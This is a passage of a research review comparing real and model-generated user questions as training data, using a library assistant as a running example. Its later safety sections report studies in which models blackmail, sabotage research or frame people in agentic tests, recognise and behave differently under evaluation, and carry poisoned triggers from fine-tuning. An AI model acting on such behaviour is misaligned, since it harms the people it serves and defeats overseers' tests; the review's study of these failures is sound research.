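Templates improve the phrasing of generated questions and add kinds of request that a generator might not produce, but they do less to make the mix of requests realistic. About half of the questions came from a collection of search queries and another 27% from Reddit, while the two main chat logs supplied only 15%. A template's share depends on how many documents fit it rather than how often people make that kind of request. The method also favours requests that a document can answer, so it would struggle to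 produce a patron's request for help rewording a complaint about a fine. Patel and colleagues report that complicated templates were hard to match and fill, which suggests that long, specific requests are the most likely to be lost.

### Questions grounded in web documents

A developer with no suitable log of user questions can start from documents and have a model invent a reason for asking. In *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) first searched for a web page related to each of a set of existing questions, and had a model imagine who might have asked the question and why. They then gave a model these cases as examples and had it invent a user and a motive from new web pages and write what that user would ask. This produced SynthQuestions, a set of one million questions.

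For the library, this might turn a record about home delivery into a question from someone whose father has stopped driving. The invented motive could prevent questions that only test comprehension of the record. The variety comes mostly from the web pages, and SynthQuestions scored higher for variety in meaning than the other synthetic sets compared.

However, Zhu and colleagues selected for difficulty. They started with 1.92 million conversations, reduced these to 690,000 by cleaning and removing similar questions, and kept the 29,000 that a model gave full marks on seven criteria, including specificity and problem-solving. One of their seven sources was the model-written UltraChat, so the starting set wasn't entirely written by humans. They later discarded new questions that scored below three and preferred the highest-scoring ones in each topic. The finished questions were longer on average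 than those in any other set they compared.

A Llama 3 model trained on SynthQuestions won 15.4% of comparisons on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, while one trained on ten times as many GenQA examples won 3.0%. But SynthQuestions selected questions using criteria adapted from Arena Hard, so they resembled the test by design. The two datasets' answers also differed, so the questions may not explain the whole gap. The result supports using hard, specific questions to teach hard tasks, but it provides very little evidence about simple, casual questions to the library, such as "what time u close today".

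### Selecting questions after generation

Selection can also make a set more realistic if the developer knows the real mix of questions. The library's 1,000 questions include five per record, so only 50 concern the ten popular records, which should have about 56% of the questions that records can answer. If the library keeps all 50 and a random 40 of the other 950, the resulting 90 questions have the right balance. To finish with 1,000, it would have to generate about 11,000 and discard 91% of them. Like reweighting, selection corrects the proportions but can't supply missing questions.

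In general, the chance of keeping question x should be proportional to P(x)/Q(x), its probability among real questions divided by its probability among generated ones. A filter that keeps questions that look realistic may remove stiff phrasing, but it doesn't correct the mix of subjects.

Developers often use a language model as the filter, since asking people to read thousands of questions is expensive. In *PQR*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models' ratings agree with people's. PQR searches for realistic questions that a shopping assistant answers badly. It alternates between rewriting questions, for example by adding a typo or a persona, and revising the prompt that produces them. Three models from different companies rated how human each question seemed, and their average rating had a rank correlation of 0.73 with human ratings.

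That correlation is good enough to separate very artificial questions from believable ones, but less useful for choosing between two good generators. In the main comparison, the model judges gave PQR 3.66 out of 5 and a rival method called GEPA 3.81. Three people who build shopping assistants preferred PQR, by 2.50 to 2.24 out of 3, and gave real shoppers' questions 2.69. The human ratings are uncertain too, because the three experts agreed only moderately about realism. The correlation would probably be lower among questions that are all fairly realistic, because it covers methods of very different quality, which makes agreement easier.

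Lu and colleagues also compared variety with that of real shoppers' questions instead of trying to maximise it. The average distance in meaning was 0.55 for PQR's questions, 0.53 for the shoppers' questions and 0.36 for GEPA's. PQR used about 14,000 tokens per question, so 1,000 library questions would take about 14 million. PQR is designed to find questions that make the assistant fail, so its questions are a biased sample.

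Some of its realism is superficial. One of the questions it produced was "How many audo inputs can I utlize a 3.5mm connector?" The typos came from an instruction to alter a few letters. People make typos, but a shopper in a hurry would be more likely to type "use" than "utilize". To catch this kind of mistake, a developer needs to compare the errors in a large generated set with those in real messages.

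## Training experiments on general ability

Unrealistic or repetitive questions could still produce a good assistant. To find out whether they do, researchers have to train student models on different questions and compare the results. A fair comparison uses the same student model, the same number of examples and the same model to write the answers, so that only the questions differ. The comparisons of GenQA with UltraChat and with SynthQuestions did not isolate the effect of the questions, because the answers differed too.

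The choice of model that writes the answers can have a large effect on general ability. Feuer and Hegde trained six copies of a Llama base model on 250,000 WildChat conversations, changing only which model had written the answers. The trained models scored between 6.03 and 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations in which a language model marks each answer out of 10.

Older evidence often mixes the two. *Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) surveyed five kinds of model-written data, from classification labels to free text, and concluded that training on such data can make models worse. It is weak evidence about questions in particular, because instructions were only one of the five kinds and Das and colleagues described the survey as preliminary.

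### Real and generated questions with the same answers

Ma and colleagues came closest to a clean test. They took the opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, removed toxic conversations and duplicates, and had strong open models write new answers. They compared this dataset with Magpie sets, in which a chat model had also written the questions. The table gives MT-Bench scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 student.

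| Examples in each set | Model that answered the human questions | Model that answered the Magpie questions | Score with human questions | Score with Magpie questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49,052 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 405B | 6.20 | 5.61 |
| 200,000 | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 27B | 6.50 | 5.82 |
| 300,000 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 70B | 6.54 | 6.40 |

In the top two rows, the answering model and the number of examples are the same for both sets, and human questions lead by 0.59 and 0.68 points. In the bottom row, human questions lead by only 0.14, even though a larger model answered them. One likely reason is that this Magpie set contains multi-turn conversations, which help prepare a model for MT-Bench's second turns, while the human set contains only single questions.

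Better answers improved scores much more than human questions did. When Ma and colleagues trained the same student on the LMSYS questions with the original answers from 2023, it scored 4.15, even though the researchers had picked the best answer wherever a question had several. New answers from Llama 3.1 405B raised the score to 6.82, a gain about four times as large as the lead from human questions.

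The way Ma and colleagues matched dataset sizes may have favoured the human questions. They had a model score all of the roughly 450,000 human-question examples and kept only the best, which was 11% in the smallest comparison. This follows Magpie's own filtering method, but the scores rate the answers, so the human sets may have had better answers even though the same model wrote the answers for both kinds of question. With Gemma's answers, the best 200,000 examples produced a slightly better student (6.50) than all 453,671 (6.40), although more than doubling the data would normally help. A random sample of the human questions would have made a fairer test.

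The two matched comparisons also used a single small student and one benchmark. The group that collected LMSYS-Chat-1M built MT-Bench too, so the human questions may resemble the test more than they resemble other users' questions. Ma and colleagues report a variation of about 0.1 between runs, but they measured this by sampling a trained student's answers five times, so it doesn't include variation from retraining the student.

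Ma and colleagues also trained three other student models on the full human set and the multi-turn Magpie set. The human set gave higher scores with Gemma 2 9B (6.79 against 6.47) and Qwen 2.5 7B (7.10 against 5.61), but a lower score with OLMo 2 13B (6.49 against 6.85). With OLMo, the human set scored lower only on second turns (5.39 against 6.50) and led on first turns (7.50 against 7.16). Ma and colleagues consider this lead sufficient, since their set has no second turns to learn from. However, the human set had more examples and its answers came from a larger model, so the first-turn lead may not come from the questions. When Gemma answered the same human questions, OLMo's score fell to 5.44.

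On balance, real questions were probably better training data than Magpie's in these tests. We can't tell from these results whether real questions would also be better than those from a generator like the library's, which would work from records and a plan of what to vary.

### Mathematics and code

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, similarly compared 62 sources of reasoning questions. For each source, they made 31,600 examples with answers written by DeepSeek-R1 and trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them.

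Guha and colleagues found no clear pattern between human and generated question sources overall. In mathematics, the best generated source and the best human source had nearly the same average benchmark scores, 58.8 and 58.5. In science, questions that a model had extracted from organic chemistry textbooks scored 45.3, and physics questions from the forum StackExchange scored 43.2. In code, the two highest scores, 27.5 and 25.3, came from questions written by people.

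The choice of questions still mattered a great deal. The lowest-ranked mathematics source scored 38.6, about 20 points below the best, so choosing a poor source could lower a model's score far more than choosing a generated one. Some of that gap may come from repetition, because Guha and colleagues brought every source to 31,600 examples by repeating questions from the small ones, which therefore had fewer distinct questions.

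Generated questions suit mathematics and code partly because the tests are exam and competition problems. A student has to solve a well-posed problem, and it doesn't matter whether anyone would type it into a chat window. Models can also imitate the style of competition problems more easily than that of a hurried user.

Another reason is that a program can often check the answers, which also exposes bad questions. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models on programming tasks for which models had written the problems, solutions and tests. Its generator combined concepts extracted from 10,000 existing pieces of code. Other models wrote several solutions to each task, and a program ran these on the same inputs and took the most common output as correct. With eight solutions per problem, this vote was right 94.7% of the time on existing problems with known answers.

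Wu and colleagues then had GPT-5 try every task and removed the 36.9% on which it passed no tests, assuming that most of these were ambiguous or incomplete. This may also have removed some valid tasks that were too hard for GPT-5. People examined 150 of the remaining tasks and judged 90% to be well defined and 87.3% of the chosen solutions to be correct.

The library can't check its questions this way. A message such as "cant renew my book" has several good replies, so disagreement between answering models wouldn't show that the question was faulty.

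Difficulty matters most in reinforcement learning, where the student writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The student usually attempts each question several times and learns from the differences between the scores. If it has probability p of passing, the chance that eight attempts include both a pass and a failure is

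1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

If a student model has probability p of answering a question correctly, the chance that eight independent attempts include both right and wrong answers is 99% when p is 0.5 but 8% when p is 0.99. The student therefore learns very little from a question it nearly always gets right, however realistic. A developer may do better with unusually hard problems than with a representative sample.

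A generator rewarded only for difficulty could earn its reward by writing unsolvable problems. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) avoids this by rewarding difficulty only when a verifier accepts the problem. It estimates difficulty from how often the current student model succeeds. Selecting for difficulty also helped without reinforcement learning. Guha and colleagues trained better students by selecting questions that a model rated as hard, or that drew long answers, than by using the filters common in earlier stages of training.

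Training on hard questions can leave a student model weaker on easy ones. Wu and colleagues compared 25,000 generated tasks, each with eight solutions, with a set of real competition tasks containing the same number of tokens. The student trained on the generated set did slightly worse overall but better on medium and hard problems. They attribute the worse overall result mainly to the generated set having fewer distinct tasks, which covered easy and common problems less well. The two sets came from different pipelines, so their solutions probably differed too.

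*Combinatorial Synthesis* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on generated coding problems as underexplored. *X-Coder* is one of the papers that have tried it. After fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on generated tasks and tests raised its 14-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems, from 64.2% to 67.5%. Generated problems can therefore improve a model at this stage, but this result doesn't show whether real ones would have worked better.

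### Changing diversity on purpose

Most comparisons of question sources change variety, difficulty and subject at once. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to change only variety. GPT-4o wrote 30 question-and-answer pairs about each of many long stories. The researchers made seven versions of this set, replacing anywhere from none to all of the pairs with groups of five paraphrases of the same question. They trained student models with 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted the answers in a real dataset.

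In the main experiment, more varied datasets generally produced better students, but real data always produced the best ones. The pattern changed with the size of the dataset and the student. In runs with different amounts of data, the smallest student got worse as variety increased, while the 1-billion-parameter student improved and then got worse.

Zhu and colleagues also started with about 2,200 real examples and gradually added generated ones. The additions generally helped, but less varied ones helped more, especially for the 1-billion-parameter student. That student got worse when generated examples reached 80% of the set. They conclude that moderate variety is best when a developer has little real data and the generated data closely resembles it.

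However, the design doesn't isolate the effect of the questions. Going by the paper's notation, the paraphrases reworded real questions and kept their human answers, so the less varied sets may also have been closer to the real data. The score also measures how well a student predicts human answers, which favours real training data even if the generated questions are just as good.

A second task shows that variety can increase while realism falls. GPT-4o wrote short stories on between 20 and 10,000 topics, and the students learned to write the final sentence. More topics made the stories more varied than the real ones, but increased the KL divergence between their distribution and the real one from 2.45 to 3.02. Students trained on real stories still did better, and adding generated stories to 2,000 real ones made the students steadily worse. The task contains no users' questions, so this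 is only indirect evidence about them.

*X-Coder* reports a simpler test of whether new questions help more than new answers to old ones. Wu and colleagues trained students on three sets of 64,000 solutions each. The student trained on 64,000 tasks with one solution each did best, followed by those trained on 16,000 tasks with four solutions each and 8,000 tasks with eight. Increasing the number of distinct tasks from 32,000 to 200,000, with one solution each, raised the score from 43.7% to 62.7%, though this also increased the amount of training data.

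Guha and colleagues found that using several answers per question, up to sixteen, was a good way to enlarge a limited source. They also got better results from the best one or two sources than from a mixture of eight or sixteen. The two studies are compatible. New questions usually help more than new answers to existing ones, but a developer who has used up the good questions may do better with more answers than with questions from a poor source.

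### One generator or several

If one model's questions are too alike, the library might use several models. The most direct experiment on combining models, Schaffelder and Gatt's *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), tested answers rather than questions. They kept the questions from Dolly, a set of 15,000 questions and answers written by people, and replaced the answers with ones from either a single Llama model or four models of similar size, including that Llama model. They then trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on the resulting data.

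They measured variety with perplexity, which is 1 for a fully predictable text and rises as the text gets harder for a model to predict. The table gives the original Llama model's average perplexity on the answers each student wrote after training.

| Training answers | 8B student | 70B student |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| One Llama model of the student's size | 1.26 | 1.15 |
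| Four models of about that size | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

Training on one model's answers made the students more predictable, and training on four models' answers made them less so. Students trained on four models' answers also predicted human-written text better than those trained on one model's. But training on human answers had a much larger effect, so a mixture of models fell far short of the variety of human writing.

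The single source was always a Llama model, the same family as the students, so the benefit may come from using other families rather than several models. Schaffelder and Gatt didn't test a set written entirely by, say, Qwen, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of diversity from that of other differences between models.

A mixture had no consistent effect on safety either. Schaffelder and Gatt counted how many responses to harmful requests were both dangerous and well written. For the 70-billion-parameter student, larger source models led to fewer such responses when one model wrote the training answers, but more when four did.

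More varied output does not necessarily mean better performance either. Feuer and Hegde also blended answers from several models, but the blend scored about the average of its parts on their benchmarks. Both studies kept the questions fixed, so it is still unclear whether several models would write a better set of questions than one.

### Reinforcement learning with simulated users

Reinforcement learning makes it easier to isolate the user's side of a conversation because the model being trained writes its own answers. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained a 3-billion-parameter assistant in conversations with several simulated users. They kept the starting assistant, the scoring rules and the two scoring models the same.

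All the simulated users in the table below came from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Three were prompted, and a fourth was trained on real users' messages from WildChat. Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulator, by having it write the next reply in real WildChat conversations. They tested the assistants on WildBench, which contains 1,024 other conversations from WildChat. For each conversation, three models checked the assistant's reply against about eleven requirements.

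| User's side during training | Requirements met | Wins against the starting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.1% | – |
| Prompted model writes every message | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Real opening message, then prompted model | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Prompted model with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Model trained on WildChat users | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Real conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% |

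The closest comparison of real and generated questions is between the two versions that differ in their opening messages. The assistant trained with real openings beat the one trained with generated openings by 55.2% to 44.8%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, the result was 53.1% to 46.9%, just outside the margin of error.

WildBench favours anything based on WildChat, including the real openings. To check the results with people, Suh and colleagues had 283 participants write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. The assistant trained with the fully prompted user won 50.6% of comparisons with the starting assistant, no measurable improvement. The one trained with the WildChat simulator won 58.1% against the starting assistant and 57.3% against the assistant trained with the prompted user. These results support training on realistic users, at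 least for writing tasks. The participants didn't try the assistant trained with real openings, so the evidence about opening questions alone comes only from WildBench.

The WildChat simulator raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing compared with the fully prompted user, but made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those two subjects depends mostly on problem-solving ability. This would also help explain why generated mathematics questions did as well as human ones in *OpenThoughts*.

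Prompting a stronger model to play the user didn't significantly improve results. Replacing the original model with a newer 32-billion-parameter one raised the share of requirements met only from 57.7% to 59.2%. Simulators trained on WildChat did improve with size, from 60.7% with 7 billion parameters to 64.8% with 32 billion.

Suh and colleagues also compared the simulated messages with real ones on nine measures. Simulators that matched real messages in meaning and length, and ended conversations at the right point, tended to produce better assistants. Matching users' capitalisation or average word length had no clear relation to the assistant's performance. The comparison covers few simulators, so the evidence is tentative, but it suggests that what the library's simulated patrons ask matters more than whether they use capital letters.

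### Training a model of the user

The best simulator in that study needed real messages for training. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, on the website of Stanford's HumanLM project, Wu and Khatua describe spending a month trying to train one without them. They wanted a model that could write the comment a real person would leave on a Reddit post. They used the same reinforcement learning method to train one model on 10,000 comments written by a language model and another on about 10,000 real comments. The reward measured how similar in meaning the model's comment was to the one in the dataset.

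The reward rose steadily with generated comments but hardly moved with real ones. Wu and Khatua think this is because language models write alike. Comments by GPT-4o-mini were also easy for Qwen3-8B to predict, while real comments varied much more and were harder to predict. When a post asked whether social media and politics were ruining people's lives, generated comments agreed or disagreed for similar reasons, but some real users mocked the person asking.

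Wu and Khatua's experiment concerns a model of users, which has to write the user's message rather than answer it as an assistant would. A library patron's question can be hard to predict even when its answer, such as the closing time, is easy to learn. The flat reward therefore doesn't show whether an assistant would learn more or less from real questions.

Wu and Khatua compare rewards during training on real and generated comments, and the generated comments were easier to match. This doesn't show that training on real comments produced a worse model of users. Even a perfect simulator might get a low reward on real comments, because it could write something another user would plausibly have written and still not match the comment in the dataset. The experiment does show that a rising reward on generated comments is poor evidence that a model is learning to imitate people.

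### Short, misspelt and incomplete messages

If real messages are unavailable, a developer might make clean questions messier. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, 2025) tested this with about 123,000 training examples. They altered up to 100% of the instructions by deleting, shuffling, replacing or inserting words, or by adding misspellings, and left the answers unchanged. They tested four models on general benchmarks with both clean and similarly altered instructions.

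The gains were mostly small. On a general-knowledge test with every instruction altered, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 72.8% after training on fully altered instructions and 71.4% after training on clean ones. A Qwen model of similar size scored 80.6% and 80.5%, respectively.

The clearest effect was on a smaller Qwen model, tested on difficult reasoning tasks. With altered test instructions, the model scored 54.9% before fine-tuning, 50.6% after fine-tuning on clean instructions, and 54.8% after fine-tuning on a set in which half the instructions were altered. Fine-tuning on only clean instructions had made the model more sensitive to altered ones, and including altered instructions in training prevented this. The two fine-tuned versions did about equally well on clean test instructions.

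These changes only roughly imitate how users write. People make typos and leave out small words, but they rarely shuffle a quarter of their words. Alajrami and colleagues also left the rest of each input intact, such as the passage to be shortened or the options in a multiple-choice question. A model can often work out the task from that material, which may be why shuffling every word of the training instructions did little harm in one of their tests. A patron's message usually includes no such material.

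Deleting words from a question can also leave it mismatched with its answer, as with the car searches that left out a requirement. To teach a student to ask for the missing detail, the library would have to change the answer too.

Suh and colleagues' simulators give some indirect evidence on incomplete messages, because the one trained on WildChat tends to be ambiguous and to withhold information. The assistant trained with the fully prompted user scored 88.5 out of 100 with that user but 72.9 with the WildChat simulator. The assistant trained with the WildChat simulator scored 88.7 with the fully prompted user and 82.5 with the WildChat simulator. It also scored higher, 82.8 to 73.0, with another simulator trained on later conversations with different chatbots, so its advantage wasn't limited to the simulator it was trained with. Suh and colleagues didn't test withheld information separately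 from the simulators' other characteristics, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from training on incomplete messages.

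## Training experiments on values and safe behaviour

Training an assistant to behave well under pressure depends on generated questions even more than general training does, because many of the situations are rare or private. Suppose the library wants its assistant never to tell one patron what another has borrowed. Few patrons would ask what someone else has borrowed, and their messages would be among the most sensitive in any log. Other situations may never have happened, such as an assistant reading the staff's email and finding that they plan to replace it.

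Because a developer writing such questions has one behaviour in mind, the questions tend to be alike, which increases the risk that the student model learns the wrong cue. If every generated request mentions "another patron's borrowing records", the model might refuse those requests but answer somebody who types "what did my ex take out last week".

### When behaviour depends on wording

Shaib and colleagues showed that a student can learn such a cue when researchers build it into the data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found cues that nobody had planned. They studied Tülu 3, whose training data is public. One of its datasets teaches the model to challenge false assumptions, and about 250 of its about 11,000 prompts are questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The trained model also rejected true claims in this form. For example, it denied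 that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

To test the cause, the researchers trained models on different numbers of these examples. Removing some of them, or adding questions about real inventions, made the models reject fewer true claims. All the models still rejected over 90% of the false ones. The answers in the original examples were correct, so the problem was that the questions included too few true claims worded like the false ones.

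Style can have a similar effect. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's training data, 85% of the time in one coding dataset, and the model sometimes answered elaborately worded questions unrelated to coding with code. Murray and colleagues also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, without changing their meaning. The model's answers became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. A Qwen model not trained on those exercises hardly changed.

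### Training on ethical dilemmas

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether good behaviour carries over to situations unlike the training questions. In their tests, the model acts as an agent that can achieve its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

They first trained the model on about 10,000 generated scenarios built like the tests, keeping only transcripts in which it behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new answers to similar scenarios with an extra instruction, such as to be open about uncertainty and to work within established rules, and removed the instruction before training. The model turned down the unethical option in both sets, but discussed its reasons more often in the second. The best version reduced the rate to about 3%.

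They also trained the model on the advice conversations described earlier, in which only the user faces a dilemma. The table compares the main results. Its figure for the full advice set is calculated from the 19-fold reduction that Kutasov and colleagues report for the last step of their pipeline.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
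| Scenarios like the tests, ordinary answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, better-reasoned answers | 30 million | About 3% |
| More scenarios like the tests, better-reasoned answers | 85 million | About 1% |
| Requests for advice, full pipeline | 3 million | About 1% |
| Requests for advice, questions not rewritten | Not given | 2% |
| Requests for advice, answers not rewritten | Not given | 19% |

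The advice set did as well as a set 28 times larger. It also produced the best overall score on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests seems to carry over less well to new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

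The advice set's success may not be due to its questions, because Claude also reread each finished conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote the answer. Without that step, the advice set gave 19%, barely better than no added training. The scenarios like the tests gave about 3% without rewriting, though that set was about ten times the size of the full advice set. Questions unlike the test therefore worked well only with very good answers.

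### Rewriting the questions or the answers

Skipping the step that made the questions more natural gave 2%, within the margin of error of the full pipeline's result. A developer with a limited budget should therefore spend it on the answers first. But the result is weak evidence on whether realistic questions matter.

Claude wrote the questions in both versions from the same scenarios. The published example suggests that even the rewritten questions could be long and tidy. The experiment therefore compares two sets of artificial questions, and dilemmas typed by real people might have given a different result. There was also almost no room for improvement, and the test could not reliably detect a drop in the rate from 2% to 1%.

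These tests could also miss a weakness in how the student handles short, messy messages. To find one, a researcher would have to test the student on dilemmas that users mention carelessly or in passing, for example when a patron asks how to reset a password and adds that the account is her sister's.

### Changing what surrounds the question

A student's behaviour can also depend on the setting of a conversation. Kutasov and colleagues blame much of Claude 4's misbehaviour on safety training that was almost entirely chat without tools. They think that in situations the training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned from web text and fiction about how an AI behaves.

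They tested this in reinforcement learning, starting with conversations in which a user makes a harmful request. They left the user's messages unchanged but added descriptions of tools, which the model never needed, and wrote longer, more varied system prompts. When they mixed in these versions, the model's behaviour on the tests improved faster, by what they call a small but significant amount.

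This suggests that a developer can improve a training set without writing any new questions. However, the tests also contain tools and detailed system prompts, so adding these to the training data made it more similar to the tests as well as more varied. Either change could explain the improvement, and adding variety that the tests lack would help to distinguish between them.

The library's training examples should have a realistic setting as well as realistic user messages. If its assistant can renew loans and look up accounts, some of the examples where a user asks for another patron's records should include those tools. Otherwise the student model practises refusing only when it couldn't have found the records anyway.

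### Advice and character training elsewhere

Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind adapted the advice method for Gemini 3 Flash. A stronger Gemini model wrote the training conversations, each consisting of a single request for difficult advice and an answer that showed desirable traits. The researchers then tested the trained model in four very different settings. In one, it played a therapist whose client tried to get it to confirm delusions. In two others, it had tools and a reason to break rules. In the last, another model pressed it for five turns to abandon its traits. The training improved results in all four settings, though only mildly in some. This is further evidence that artificial questions can teach behaviour that carries over to other settings.

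The same project shows how sensible examples can teach the wrong rule. The researchers wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, so they generated unclear questions and paired them with answers that asked for clarification. The student then asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" If every training question calls for a behaviour, a student can reduce its loss by always behaving that way, so it also needs questions where the behaviour is out of place.

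Mixing the generated conversations with ordinary chat data helped considerably. Without the chat data, the student model sometimes became worse at using tools, because the generated conversations contained no tool use. In some tests, a developer could mistake this lost ability for better values, because a model that can't use a tool may look like one that refused to misuse it.

The researchers also looked for overused patterns in the dataset. They had a model list recurring patterns in batches of transcripts, merge the lists, and count each pattern in a larger sample. They then removed the answers that opened by validating the user's feelings and retrained the student. The share of its answers that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%, but its score on the delusion test stayed about the same. The rewritten questions in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment could likewise have changed the trained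 model's answers in ways that their tests missed.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used generated questions to give three small open models personas such as sarcastic, loving or deliberately harmful. They wrote roughly ten statements describing each persona and several questions for each statement, had a Llama model generate more questions, and added prompts from LIMA, an existing dataset. A teacher model answered in character and the student answered normally. Preference training then taught the student to favour the teacher's answers over its own.

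In a second stage, the student wrote its own training data. It gave 1,000 answers to each of ten prompts, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. This stage made the personas more stable, even though ten prompts repeated 1,000 times each provide very little diversity of questions. In one test, the original model answered a prompt from another dataset, and the trained model then continued after the message "Tell me more". A classifier's F1 score for identifying the intended persona in the continuation rose from 0.79 to 0.95 for the Llama student.

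A small number of strange questions can evidently teach a model a general manner, provided that the answers are varied. But an assistant can be sarcastic in every reply, whereas to behave safely it has to distinguish a patron's request for her own records from a request for somebody else's. Maiya and colleagues did not compare real questions with generated ones, so their results don't show whether realistic questions would have worked better.

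### Teaching facts without questions

For some purposes, developers can avoid writing user questions. To teach Claude what its constitution contains, Kutasov and colleagues compared training on imitation web documents about it with training on the same material in chat form. Claude converted each document to chat by writing a user question that a lightly rephrased version of the document would answer. Models trained on the documents recalled more facts and made up fewer than models trained on the chats, but did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values.

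Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models normally learn facts from documents, whereas chat may teach a model that the assistant tends to make up information on this subject. The questions may also have affected the result. Few people would ask a question that naturally calls for a whole blog post in reply, so the comparison tests an unusual kind of chat data.

Models can learn to describe rules without reliably following them. In Google DeepMind's project, early models trained on documents could describe the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined this gap using a charter of invented rules for assigning ships to trade routes. They trained a model on documents describing an AI that follows the charter, then on 8,192 questions where following the charter and maximising profit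 led to the same answer. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the questions with ones whose answers favoured profit, that fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

The 8,192 questions were consistent with both motives, so the student could not learn from them which one to follow. A library might make the same mistake if it generated only requests in which protecting privacy is also the easiest way to please the patron.

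In another experiment, the documents described seven rules, but the training questions required only five. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents. Documents can therefore partly make up for rules missing from the questions, at least in this fictional setting. Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may differ from those of the leading developers.

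### Whether models recognise tests

If a model can tell an artificial prompt from a real one, it might behave better in a test than in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether complete transcripts came from tests or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

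This doesn't show that GPT-5.2 could recognise machine-written questions. The tests included AIME, a mathematics competition whose problems people write, and some real conversations looked like tests because users were trying out the model or doing schoolwork. The researchers also asked the model directly, which shows what it can detect rather than what it notices while answering. Without being asked, it mentioned in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts from two groups of such tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

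Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested whether internal activity in six open models differed between real use and evaluation. They measured how each model's activity differed between statements such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and used that difference to separate real WildChat messages from prompts in an honesty test. At each model's best layer, a randomly chosen WildChat message ranked as more like real use than a randomly chosen test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some layers did worse than chance. In the Olmo models, the separation existed before fine-tuning and grew after supervised fine-tuning. At least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of evaluation awareness.

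WildChat messages and test prompts also differ in layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), which studies one small Llama model, argues that measurements of evaluation awareness may reflect a prompt's format instead of any understanding of its purpose. That would weaken the claim that models know they are being tested. Developers would still have much the same problem, because a model that responds to format can behave differently when real users write in another format.

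It is clearer that models recognise tests than that this recognition changes their behaviour. Williams and colleagues report that awareness of being tested seemed to influence GPT-5.2's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated use. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being in a test much more than earlier models did, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

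Real questions make better tests. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. The resulting transcripts looked about as much like tests as real conversations did. When the rate of some kind of misbehaviour changed substantially between models, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour where the researchers could compare the method with a set of deliberately difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time and the prompts were right 54% of the time. Predictions from recent conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for predictions from older conversations in WildChat.

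### Whether training makes good behaviour conditional

None of these tests shows what a student model learns from artificial questions. The clearest training evidence concerns bad behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no harmful answers to a set of ordinary questions. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

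They found the same pattern with insecure computer code. Even after further training on 10,000 examples of good chat behaviour, a model could look safe on ordinary questions but still misbehave when asked to format its answer like code. The good examples had apparently taught it to behave well in chat without removing what it had learned about code.

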